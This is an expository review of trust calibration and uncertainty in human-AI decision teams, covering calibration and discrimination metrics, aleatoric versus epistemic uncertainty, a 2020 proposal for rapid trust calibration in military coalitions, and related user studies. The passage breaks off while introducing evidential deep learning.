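# Epistemic Uncertainty and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams

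## Trust, confidence and the two kinds of uncertainty

In AI-assisted decision-making, a model produces an output about a case and a person decides what to do with it. The output may be a diagnosis, a risk score, a recommended action or a chatbot's answer to a question. The person often has their own opinion, and sometimes has information about the case that the model lacks. How well this works depends a good deal on whether the person can tell when the model is likely to be wrong.

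*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) breaks AI-advised decision-making into a repeating cycle. An input $x_t$ arrives, such as a hospital patient's record. The model recommends an action $h(x_t)$, such as a place in a costly outpatient programme for people at risk of readmission. The doctor makes a decision $u_t$. The team then receives a reward $r_t$, which depends on what the doctor did, what the best action would have been, and penalties for things such as time spent deciding. The team's performance is the sum of these rewards, so the model's accuracy affects it only through the doctor's decisions. Even with a good model, the team can perform poorly if the doctor follows the model when it is wrong and overrides it when it is right. The hope is for complementarity, which *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026)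 defines as people and AI together outperforming either alone.

### Trust and reliance

Psychologists have defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable, and as the act of making oneself vulnerable. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, relates these definitions through a sequence borrowed from social psychology: beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. In this account, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) argues that systems should explain their outputs and report their uncertainty so that people can set their trust case by case. It uses a narrower definition of trust, suited to single decisions. A person's trust level is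 how far they believe that the system's output is correct, or useful for the purpose at hand. Trustworthiness is how much trust the system warrants. Reliance is what the person does with the output: accepting it, adjusting towards it or rejecting it.

The same trust level can lead to different actions, depending on the stakes. In a game that Bansal and colleagues built, a worker earns 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses by declining. If $p$ is the probability that the recommendation is right, accepting makes money on average only when $0.04p > 0.16(1-p)$, which means $p > 0.8$. A worker with a trust level of 75% should therefore decline the recommendation, even though they think it is probably right. Lee and See note that an operator may also trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no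 time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer trust from acceptance rates, or reliance from a trust questionnaire.

Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. Lee and See use the older words misuse and disuse for roughly the same failures. As an example of misuse, they cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite some paper mills where operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

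Evaluations should count errors of both overreliance and underreliance. If a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, someone who accepts every answer makes 20 errors of overreliance and none of underreliance, while someone who rejects every answer makes 80 errors of underreliance and none of overreliance. Telling people to trust the system more, or to trust it less, mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. To reduce both, people need some way to distinguish the system's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

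Neither count shows that the person reasoned badly. Someone who accepts a wrong output from a usually reliable system, with no warning sign in view, may have decided well and been unlucky. Automation bias and algorithm aversion, by contrast, are faulty tendencies. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. Algorithm aversion is trusting a system less than its record warrants. Gonzalez and colleagues note that trust can fall sharply after a person sees the system make an error, though a conspicuous error can also help people learn where the system fails.

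Lee and See argue that appropriate reliance depends partly on how well trust matches what the automation can do. Trust may be too high overall (overtrust) or too low (distrust). It may also have poor resolution, which means that large differences in the system's capability produce only small differences in trust. Finally, it may lack specificity, as when a person trusts a whole system although only some of its functions are reliable, or keeps trusting it in a situation where it no longer performs well. Someone whose average level of trust is right can still have either of these last two problems, and so misjudge whether to rely on the system for a particular patient.

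### Two meanings of calibration

The word "calibration" does two jobs in this field, and it is easy to run them together. Trust calibration concerns the person: it is the process by which someone sets their trust level to match how trustworthy the system is. Confidence calibration concerns stated probabilities. Confidence here means the probability that a model or a person gives to an answer being correct, or to some stated outcome, and confidence is well calibrated when it agrees with the actual rate of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated when, at every confidence level $p$ from 0 to 1,

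$$\Pr(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence is } p)=p.$$

Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should turn out right.

A user's trust can be well calibrated when the system's confidence is not, and vice versa. A doctor may learn from long use that a system is right about three times in four when it reports 95% confidence, and trust it accordingly. Her trust is well calibrated, although the system is overconfident. A colleague who treats a well-calibrated system's 60% as near certainty trusts it too much.

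The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin $B_m$ one compares the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, with the share of predictions that were right, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

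Suppose a model gives 60 answers with average confidence of 90%, of which 45 are right (75%), and 40 answers with average confidence of 60%, of which 24 are right (60%). The first bin is off by 15 points and the second is exact, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$. The ECE does not show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, because the formula takes absolute values.

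Discrimination is a separate quality: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measure it with the area under the curve, or AUC. The name comes from a graph, but the quantity has a plain reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; the AUC is the probability that the right one carries the higher confidence. With $N_+$ right answers of confidence $C_i$ and $N_-$ wrong answers of confidence $C_j$,

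$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_+N_-}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+}\sum_{j=1}^{N_-}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}(C_i>C_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(C_i=C_j)\Bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The half point for ties is a standard convention. Steyvers and colleagues leave it out of their formula, which matters only when confidences coincide. If a model's right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and its wrong answers 70% and 50%, the right answer wins in five of the six possible pairs and the AUC is about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

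A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, because all its predictions fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy agree exactly. Its AUC is 0.5, because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to accept. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a model predicting the overall frequency of each outcome for every input gets a perfect calibration score without providing any useful predictions.

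In the reverse case, a model assigns 68% confidence to each of its 70 right answers and 62% to each of its 30 wrong ones. Its AUC is 1, so a person who noticed the pattern could tell exactly which answers to trust. Its calibration is poor, since answers at 68% are always right and answers at 62% are always wrong. With ten bins, both groups fall between 60% and 70%, their errors largely cancel, and the ECE is only 0.04. With twenty bins, the groups separate and the ECE rises to 0.41. A low ECE is therefore weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks, and Steyvers and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can understate the true error.

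Miscalibration is usually easier to repair than poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues compare methods that adjust a trained network's confidences using held-out examples with known answers. But an adjustment that keeps the confidences in the same order does not change the AUC, and if a model gives every answer 70% confidence, replacing 70% with another number cannot separate good answers from bad. These methods also assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones.

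### Chance and ignorance

A model may be 50% confident because of chance or ambiguity in the case itself, or because its training data included almost nothing similar. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two examples. Nobody can predict how a fair coin will land. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance or ambiguity in the case and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up. Uncertainty like this, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, is called epistemic.

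Their other illustration, taken from Kull and Flach, is a weather forecaster. She can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%. On another day her best estimate may be 20%, but she is unsure of that figure because she has little data. The uncertainty expressed by the 50% is mostly aleatoric, while her doubt about the 20% is epistemic, so the 50% forecast rests on better knowledge even though it sounds less decided.

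Tomsett and colleagues expect an image classifier to have high aleatoric uncertainty when a picture resembles the training images but lacks the features that distinguish two classes. They expect high epistemic uncertainty when the picture is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the training images, for example because it is noisy or shows a kind of object missing from the training set.

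A single probability cannot distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two people about to bet on a coin. One knows that it is fair, while the other knows nothing about its bias and considers every possible bias equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 1/2, the second by averaging over the possible biases. Their forecasts differ only once they see evidence: after ten heads in a row, the first still gives 1/2, but the second should now give 11/12. To show this difference in advance, a model's output must include some information about the spread of plausible probabilities. The various methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are meant to capture that spread.

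A serious objection to distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty is that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who must decide now. Bhatt and colleagues consider a cancer test for which a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability of cancer is $p$, the better report is "cancer" whenever $100p > 1-p$, that is, whenever $p$ exceeds about 1%. This threshold doesn't depend on where $p$ came from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often argue this way for a purely probabilistic treatment.

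They reply that people can often refuse or delay the decision, or reduce the uncertainty first. A doctor can order another test. A system can practise abstention, withholding its answer and passing the case to a person. The value of waiting depends on how much $p$ could change, which cannot be worked out from $p$ alone, so a defender of the single probability cannot simply add "wait and find out more" to the list of options and carry on calculating. The objection therefore holds where the options are fixed, and it is weakest in the situation discussed here, where a person is ready to take over.

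Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on the information available, so a person can sometimes help even when the model's uncertainty is aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this dependence with two groups of cases that overlap when described by one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. More data of the original kind could not remove that uncertainty. The second measurement does, although the richer model takes more examples to fit, which introduces some epistemic uncertainty. A doctor may already know something the model's data lacks, such as a patient's habit of skipping medication, an example from Bansal and colleagues that the electronic record may omit. An outcome that looks random in the model's data may therefore be fairly predictable to the doctor. Conversely, a case that is unfamiliar to the model may be just as unfamiliar to the person, and then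 handing it over gains little.

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty rest on assumptions about how the data arise, and those assumptions can fail. For example, if someone may swap a coin between tosses, past tosses no longer show how much is left to learn. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think that assessing uncertainty under such sudden changes is difficult, if not impossible.

### Mental models and the error boundary

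People decide when to rely on a system by using a mental model, a working idea of what the system can do and where it fails, rather than by consulting a probability each time. Their understanding of when the system errs matters most for reliance, more than their understanding of how it works inside.

Bansal and colleagues give this a formal target, which they call the error boundary. It is a function $f: (x, h(x)) \to \{T, F\}$ that assigns true to every input on which the model's output is correct and false to the rest. In the hospital example, the better-known decision boundary separates patients whom the model recommends for the programme from those it does not, while the error boundary separates patients it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. A doctor could know exactly which patients the model recommends without knowing when it is wrong. In its simplest form, her mental model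 is a function $m: x' \to \{T, F\}$, where $x'$ stands for the features that she can see. She will tend to overrely on the system where $m$ is true and $f$ is false, and to underrely on it where $m$ is false and $f$ is true. A finer mental model would take the system's stated confidence into account and give a probability instead of true or false, which amounts to a trust level for each case.

Some error boundaries are easier to learn than others. A boundary is parsimonious if a short description captures it. "Wrong for young patients with low blood pressure" is simpler than "wrong for old patients with high blood pressure and for young patients with low blood pressure". A boundary is stochastic if its description holds only some of the time, as when the model errs on 90% of young patients with low blood pressure. Some of this apparent randomness may arise because the model and the doctor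 have different information. Two patients who differ in the model's data may look identical to the doctor, who then cannot work out why the model failed on one and succeeded on the other. People also misjudge where the boundary lies. If a system errs on small circles, one user may come to distrust all small shapes and another only small red circles.

Learning a boundary by trial and error takes many cases with quick feedback. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the boundary is not obvious for complex data such as images, and that people working with an unfamiliar system may have no chance to learn it. The alternative is to tell people where the boundary lies. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes doing this with "behavior descriptions", short accounts written by developers of how a system performs on particular subgroups of cases.

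A shared model of machine uncertainty would go further. It is an accurate account, shared by the system and the person, of where and why the system may be wrong. For the readmission model, it would have to cover which groups of patients the model gets wrong, described by features the doctor can observe, and how often its 80% predictions have come true among patients like this one. It would distinguish a patient unlike those in the training data from one who resembles them but whose record fits either outcome. It would also include what the model never receives, such as whether the patient takes her tablets, because the doctor's own knowledge is most useful there. Accuracy matters because the system and the doctor may agree and both be wrong, for example when the system reports low uncertainty on a new kind of patient and the doctor expects it to do well there.

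The idea has a precedent in research on human teams, where members share a mental model if they understand the task and the team in similar ways. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) reports that this research links better shared models to better performance, but that it is unclear how they form when one member is a machine, or how to measure them.

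## The 2020 proposal for rapid trust calibration

Human teams usually build a shared mental model by training and working together. Tomsett and colleagues were concerned with people who must rely on an AI system before they have had that chance. Their Perspective article, published in the journal *Patterns* in July 2020, makes an argument and contains no experiment. Richard Tomsett, Alun Preece and six co-authors wrote it while working at IBM, three universities, and British and American defence laboratories.

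The Distributed Analytics and Information Science International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA) brought them together. Brady (2016) reported in *Army lab announces new alliance with UK Ministry of Defence* that the US and UK governments formed it with an IBM-led consortium of universities and companies to do the basic research behind "situational understanding in coalition operations". DAIS ITA ran until 2021, involved about 70 academics and research staff, and funded about 36 PhD students.

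### Why experience is not enough

A military coalition may form quickly in response to a changing threat, and may operate on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks at once. Tomsett and colleagues imagine analysts in such an operation using many AI services. Each service does one job, such as recognising vehicles in camera images, and different partners own different services.

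This setting creates four difficulties. The coalition may collect plenty of data during the operation but lacks the time and staff to clean and label much of it, so engineers can retrain the models only on small amounts. Conditions also change, so last month's data may be out of date. Adversaries may manipulate data to confuse the systems and their users. Finally, the network may be slow and unreliable, so services run on low-power devices near the front, and the services an analyst can reach change with her location, the state of the network and the priority of her task.

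Scarce labels, drift and manipulation all result in the services processing inputs unlike their training data, and nobody can guarantee their performance on such inputs. Because the network is unreliable, the analyst also keeps encountering services she does not know.

An analyst in this position can rarely gather the many cases with feedback that she needs to learn an error boundary. Suppose she has checked ten of a service's identifications and found them all correct. A service that is wrong a quarter of the time would still get ten in a row right about once in 18 attempts, since $0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$. Her ten checks are modest evidence about the overall error rate and almost none about which vehicles the service gets wrong. By the time she has checked enough cases, the enemy may have repainted its vehicles, or she may be using another partner's service. Often she will never find out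 what a vehicle really was. And when every decision has high stakes, learning from mistakes does too much harm. The proposal therefore calls for *rapid* trust calibration, in which the person sets her trust quickly and separately for each case.

These conditions also occur outside the military. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019), an earlier paper from the same research programme, notes that changing situations, scarce training data, noisy inputs and deceptive opponents are common in government and the public sector. A tax authority looking for fraud, for example, faces most of them.

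### The case for giving people both kinds of information

If the analyst cannot discover the system's limits for herself, the system has to show them to her. Tomsett and colleagues draw on decision-making research for the idea that trust calibration requires knowing what a system is capable of and how reliable its outputs are. They propose using explanations to show the capabilities and uncertainty estimates to show the reliability. DAIS ITA's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems* summarizes the idea by saying that interpretable systems reveal what they know and uncertainty-aware systems reveal what they do not know.

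The argument for explanations starts from a difference in objectives. Developers train a vision model to name types of vehicle, but the analyst wants to know how dangerous the enemy force is. That depends on what the vehicles can do, and the model has no information about this. It often confuses vehicles that look much alike in the training images, even if their weapons are very different. An explanation that highlights the visual features behind a classification can show the analyst that the model distinguishes vehicles differently than she does. It can also expose accidental regularities in the training data, which developers often miss before deployment.

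An explanation describes how the model used the features it learned, but not whether those features are meaningful for the current image. Uncertainty estimates help address this gap. At the start of an operation, the coalition's models have been trained only on historical data. Retraining improves them slowly because the new data are scarce, possibly contradictory and of low quality. Many inputs will remain out-of-distribution throughout the operation, so Tomsett and colleagues regard reports of epistemic uncertainty as crucial.

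The pairing is weaker than it seems, though, because an explanation of one output reveals little about a system's capabilities. The analyst would learn more about them from a record of how often the service has been right about trucks, or about anything photographed at night. Such a record is neither an explanation nor an uncertainty estimate for the present case. The best defence of the proposal on this point is that drift makes these records out of date, and the analyst needs something that responds to the image in front of her.

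### Lasswell's questions

Tomsett and colleagues treat all this as a communication problem and borrow a framework from Harold Lasswell, who in 1948 proposed analysing any act of communication by asking who says what, in what form, to whom, and with what effect. They add two questions that Braddock proposed in 1958, about the circumstances and purpose of the communication.

For the vehicle-recognition service, the "who" is the service and the "what" is, for example, that the classification relied on camouflage, or that the image is unlike anything in the training data. The form might be a highlighted picture, a percentage or a coloured warning. The "to whom" is an analyst, who may or may not know statistics, and the circumstances range from a quiet office to a vehicle under fire. The purpose is a better decision. To measure the effect, a researcher would count how many wrong and how many right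 identifications the analyst now rejects.

The questions also call for different kinds of research. Producing faithful explanations and sound uncertainty estimates is a technical problem. How, in what circumstances and to whom to present them are questions for psychologists and designers, and Tomsett and colleagues found limited evidence on these. People reason badly with probabilities, though presenting them as frequencies, such as "8 in 10", reduces some errors. People also tend to use words like "sure" and "confident" for epistemic uncertainty and "chance" or "probability" for aleatoric uncertainty, which suggests that a display should present the two differently. But a 2019 survey by van der Bles and colleagues had found no systematic studies of how epistemic uncertainty affects decisions.

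DAIS ITA researchers distinguish six roles that people can have in relation to an AI system, each with its own need for explanation. They also asked users which explanations they preferred. Users chose similar examples for images, audio and sensor data. For text, they chose LIME, a technique that estimates which words most influenced a classification. People can prefer an explanation without relying on the system more appropriately because of it.

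Lasswell's framework is a checklist and does not predict which form will work. It is mainly useful for discouraging hasty generalisation. For example, a result from students reading percentages at a desk may not hold for a patrol commander at night.

### Four vehicles

In the paper's example, an analyst assesses enemy activity using cameras in forward positions. One camera feeds a neural network that distinguishes two classes of enemy vehicle. A figure plots the images by the features the network extracts, so images the network treats as similar lie close together. One line on the plot marks the true boundary between the classes, and another marks the boundary the network has learned. The network misclassifies any image that falls between the two lines.

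Vehicles A and B are ordinary members of the two classes. They lie well within the training data and far from the network's dividing line, so the network should classify them with low epistemic uncertainty, and the analyst can accept the result.

The network cannot reliably classify Vehicle C because it has learned to distinguish the vehicle types by their camouflage. The explanation shows the analyst that the classification rested on the camouflage pattern. She knows that the enemy uses several patterns and paints any of them on any vehicle, which the developers may not have known when they trained the model. She infers that the classification may be wrong and lowers her trust. An uncertainty estimate might not have helped her, because the estimated uncertainty may be low if the pattern is a familiar one.

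Vehicle D has a new camouflage pattern that was absent from the training data. The network outputs high epistemic uncertainty, so the analyst knows not to rely on the classification. An explanation alone could mislead her. The image falls in a region of the network's feature space where the features have no established meaning, so an explanation of which features mattered may also be meaningless.

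Tomsett and colleagues call the scenario "somewhat contrived and overly simplified", but think it applies to other fields. A radiologist could use explanations to check whether a diagnostic system uses the right parts of a scan, and uncertainty estimates to notice patients unlike those at the hospital where the developers gathered their data.

The example of vehicle C supports the proposal less than it seems to. If the network relies on camouflage, it probably did so for A and B too, and their explanations would look just as suspicious. Suppose camouflage matched vehicle type in 95% of the training images but matches it only half the time in the present operation. An analyst who learns this should lower her trust from about 95% to about 50% for every vehicle, including A and B. Her mental model is now much better, but the explanation does not show her which outputs are wrong. To find out,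 she must look for a turret or wheels in the picture herself and form her own opinion. Explanations of this sort mainly correct a person's trust in the service as a whole, whereas the proposal is meant to calibrate trust case by case.

### When the explanation or the estimate is wrong

If the explanation for vehicle C highlighted the turret when the network had used the camouflage, the analyst would see a sensible reason for the classification and trust it more. She would then accept an error that she might have questioned if she had seen no explanation.

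Many techniques construct explanations after the fact for neural networks that are not interpretable in themselves. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are hard to validate and that some fail basic sanity checks. One such check replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot have depended on what the network learned. Some researchers conclude that only intrinsically interpretable models are acceptable for high-stakes decisions. Tomsett and colleagues are reluctant to give up neural networks, which do well on the images, audio and sensor data that a coalition collects. They hope instead for networks with more interpretability built in. They also suggest attaching uncertainty estimates to explanations, though they knew of only one study that had tried it.

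If the network reports low uncertainty for vehicle D, the safeguard has failed, and the analyst receives a confident classification of a vehicle unlike any in the network's training data, with an explanation that may be meaningless. Tomsett and colleagues concede that estimates of epistemic uncertainty depend on approximations and prior assumptions. They add that the prior largely determines the estimate when uncertainty is high, which makes it difficult to define a test of whether an estimate is valid. This problem affects all the methods they review to some degree, including evidential learning, which estimates how much evidence a model has for each class. An adversary trying to fool the network would want it to give a wrong answer while reporting low uncertainty.

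In practice, AI models do make errors without warning. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which an AI model must pick out the piece a person describes from 24 candidates. They asked three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, how likely each piece was to be the intended one. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, errors and stated uncertainty rose together. When they kept the instructions the same but filled the board with look-alikes, errors rose steeply, in one comparison from 19% to 50%, but stated uncertainty rose only about a fifth as much as it had with vagueness. The models often moved probability onto a single look-alike when they should have spread it over several, so they chose the wrong piece almost as confidently as the right one. The look-alikes were confusable rather than new, so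 they are an imperfect stand-in for vehicle D, but the results show that a measure of uncertainty can respond well to one source of error and barely at all to another.

As a further safeguard, the analyst may notice that she has never seen this camouflage pattern before, even though she did not know the enemy had a new one. In the case of C, too, she relied partly on her knowledge of enemy paintwork. The proposal is therefore much more useful to people who know the subject well and have time to look than to those who rely on the system because they lack that knowledge or time.

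### Systems that people can tell things

In the vehicle example, information flows only from the system to the analyst. She learns that camouflage is a bad guide, but the network will make the same mistake with the next vehicle. Tomsett and colleagues describe a longer-term aim in which information flows both ways and the two sides form a "shared conceptualization" of the problem. Such a system would be "tellable" as well as explainable, meaning that the analyst could give it new knowledge in terms she understands. The system could also assess the analyst's knowledge and biases, calibrate its own trust in her, and change how it presents information to allow for her weaknesses.

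Older AI systems used explicit symbols and rules, which people could read and edit. A neural network spreads what it has learned over many numbers, so two-way communication requires translating between these internal representations and terms people can use. Tomsett and colleagues call this translation a key open problem and suggest hybrids of neural and symbolic methods as a possible approach.

Braines, Cerutti and colleagues (2020), in *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams*, describe an early attempt. Their software, Cogni-sketch, gives people and AI services a shared canvas where both can place and link information. In one example, a user connects a nightclub's camera to a service that recognises human activities. The service, trained on a general collection of videos, keeps reporting shot-putting and hammer-throwing. The user marks these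 two classes as regular for this camera, and later stages of the analysis ignore them. In another example, a user defines a bomb attack as a combination of simpler sounds, such as an explosion and a siren, within limits of time and place, and the software turns the definition into rules a machine can apply.

Both examples work quickly because the user filters or combines the neural network's outputs without changing the network itself, so its errors remain. Filtering can also hide a real event. Someone who did hurl an object across the nightclub might well trigger the label "hammer throw", which the system now discards. False information from a person can do damage too, whether it comes from a mistaken analyst or from an adversary inside a partner's network. Subjective logic, a formal method that Tomsett and colleagues favour, can weigh evidence from sources with different levels of trust.

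There have been few tests of the two-way idea. DAIS ITA's *Cogni-Sketch* rates the software at an early stage of technical readiness and names testing its value to teams as the next step. Braines (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Human-Agent Knowledge Fusion*, reports an experiment in which 12 people used the software to analyse open-source intelligence. They completed the task, and Braines recorded their activity and their ratings of the tool's usability. The results are encouraging about the interface but don't show whether two-way exchange helps anyone notice a system's mistakes. The idea persists in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025), which proposes another conceptual model, in which people and AI agents explain their reasoning to each other and combine their confidence in joint decisions.

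### Tests in military tasks

To test the 2020 proposal directly, researchers would have four groups of people use an unfamiliar system. One group would get explanations, another uncertainty estimates, a third both, and a fourth neither. The researchers would then count how many wrong outputs each group accepted and how many correct ones it rejected. Each experiment below covers part of this test.

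*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation of drone strikes to show how much people defer when they have no information about the individual case. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its symbol, and they had to recall which it had been. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. Although the robot had introduced itself as fallible, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed 58.3% of their identifications when it disagreed. Their initial choices were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% in the rounds with disagreement.

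Participants retained some judgement, since they were more likely to give way when their answer had been wrong or they had felt less sure of it. Had they reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy would have dropped to about 46%. However, a general admission of fallibility did not protect them, which gives some indirect support to the call for warnings about particular cases.

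Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested such warnings and cited the 2020 proposal in their reasoning. They ran the same online study with 64 civilians and 65 military personnel. Each participant watched videos of two virtual house searches, shown from the searcher's point of view. A small drone flew ahead and reported on each floor whether it had detected danger. In only one house, it attached a percentage to its advice, such as "80% certainty". Its first warning was correct. On the second floor it reported that the way was clear, but the searcher then met a thief or a smoking bomb. For half the participants, the drone then explained the fault and apologized. Participants rated their trust on a six-point scale before the error, after it, and again after a third piece of advice whose outcome they did not yet know.

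Both groups trusted the drone more when it stated its certainty (3.62 against 3.36 among civilians, and 3.54 against 3.35 among the military). The error cut trust sharply, from 4.45 to 2.73 among civilians and from 4.19 to 2.71 among the military. Civilians' trust fell less when the drone had stated a percentage, and the apology helped trust recover. Neither effect was statistically significant in the military sample. Some soldiers said afterwards that colleagues would admit a misjudgement but would rarely say "I am sorry". Kox and colleagues conclude that designers should take account of the customs of the group that will use a system. The evidence for a difference between soldiers and civilians is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because they analysed the two samples separately and did not test the difference directly.

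The smaller fall in trust could reflect either better trust calibration or overtrust. Better calibration is plausible because a stated certainty of 70% implies three errors in ten, so a single error should not surprise people much. But the stated percentages were 80, 70 and 75, a range too narrow to separate good advice from bad. Participants watched videos and never chose whether to follow the drone, so the study did not measure reliance. When they rated the drone, they knew the outcome of only two pieces of advice, one of which was wrong. Higher trust in such a drone might be overtrust, and Kox and colleagues warn that maximising trust is not a goal in itself.

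Better evidence on decisions comes from civilian tasks. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas asked 445 people to make judgments such as whether a student would pass a course. People who saw the AI's prediction with an estimate of its uncertainty decided more accurately than people who saw only the prediction.

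The researchers produced the estimates by making 100 slightly altered copies of each case and looking at how the model's probabilities varied across them. Before showing anyone the results, they used the known answers to check that the estimates tracked the model's errors. They say the method would be "reckless and naive" without those answers. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right. The experiment shows that good uncertainty estimates can improve decisions when the estimates have been checked against known answers and feedback is immediate, but an analyst in a coalition would have neither the check nor the feedback.

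This setting now exists in practice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting system, in the war against Iran, and that information which had taken hours or days reached commanders in minutes. The paper also gives an example of the harm underreliance can do. In 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output and shot the aircraft down.

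Kahn and colleagues' own experiment compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers suspect that the academy's teaching about AI and high-stakes decisions is responsible, but they cannot prove it, since cadets differ from civilians in other ways and under half of those invited took part. If they are right, the 2020 argument needs a qualification, because general training in how AI systems fail could prepare soldiers for services they have never seen, even if they have no time to train on a partner's particular service.

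### Asking for clarification

Kox and colleagues suggest that an uncertain agent should ask questions, as an uncertain person would, which would be a modest form of two-way communication. For vehicle D, the system could ask the analyst whether she recognises the camouflage, and so draw on her knowledge when it is most useful.

The models that Poelitz and colleagues studied seldom asked for clarification. Working from images of the puzzle, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 targeted its questions with some success, asking on 22% of the turns where the model in the original recordings had chosen the wrong piece and on 11% of those where that model had chosen correctly.

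The researchers also showed recorded moves to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each one. One group could see the puzzle board and the others could not. People who had only the model's original messages accepted 78% of the wrong moves and 79% of the right ones, so the messages did not help them tell the two apart. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong moves to 57%. The researchers then added expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which cut acceptance of wrong moves to 36%, while acceptance of right moves stayed at 74%. With these messages, people did about as well as the group who could see the board.

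The researchers had to know the right answers to place the doubts this way. They also tested a version that a real system could use, which attached the same words wherever the model's own uncertainty estimate was high. People then accepted 50% of the wrong moves and only 60% of the right ones, which was no significant improvement on the description alone. The warnings gave people very little information, because 69% of the flagged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves in the study.

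## Evidential classifiers and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

The 2020 proposal requires better uncertainty estimates than those used for Poelitz and colleagues' automatic warnings. For vehicle D, which has the new camouflage, the network must output high uncertainty because the image is unlike anything in its training data. An ordinary classifier has no obvious way to do this.

Such a classifier usually ends with a function called softmax, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A network with ten classes therefore divides all the probability among those ten, whatever the picture shows. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) demonstrate the problem in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* by rotating a handwritten 1. A standard network classifies it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, with high probability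 in both cases.

### Counting evidence

Their alternative, evidential deep learning, replaces the softmax step with one that outputs a number $e_k \ge 0$ for each of the $K$ classes. This number is the evidence for class $k$. The rest is arithmetic:

$$\alpha_k=e_k+1,\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k,\qquad b_k=\frac{e_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}.$$

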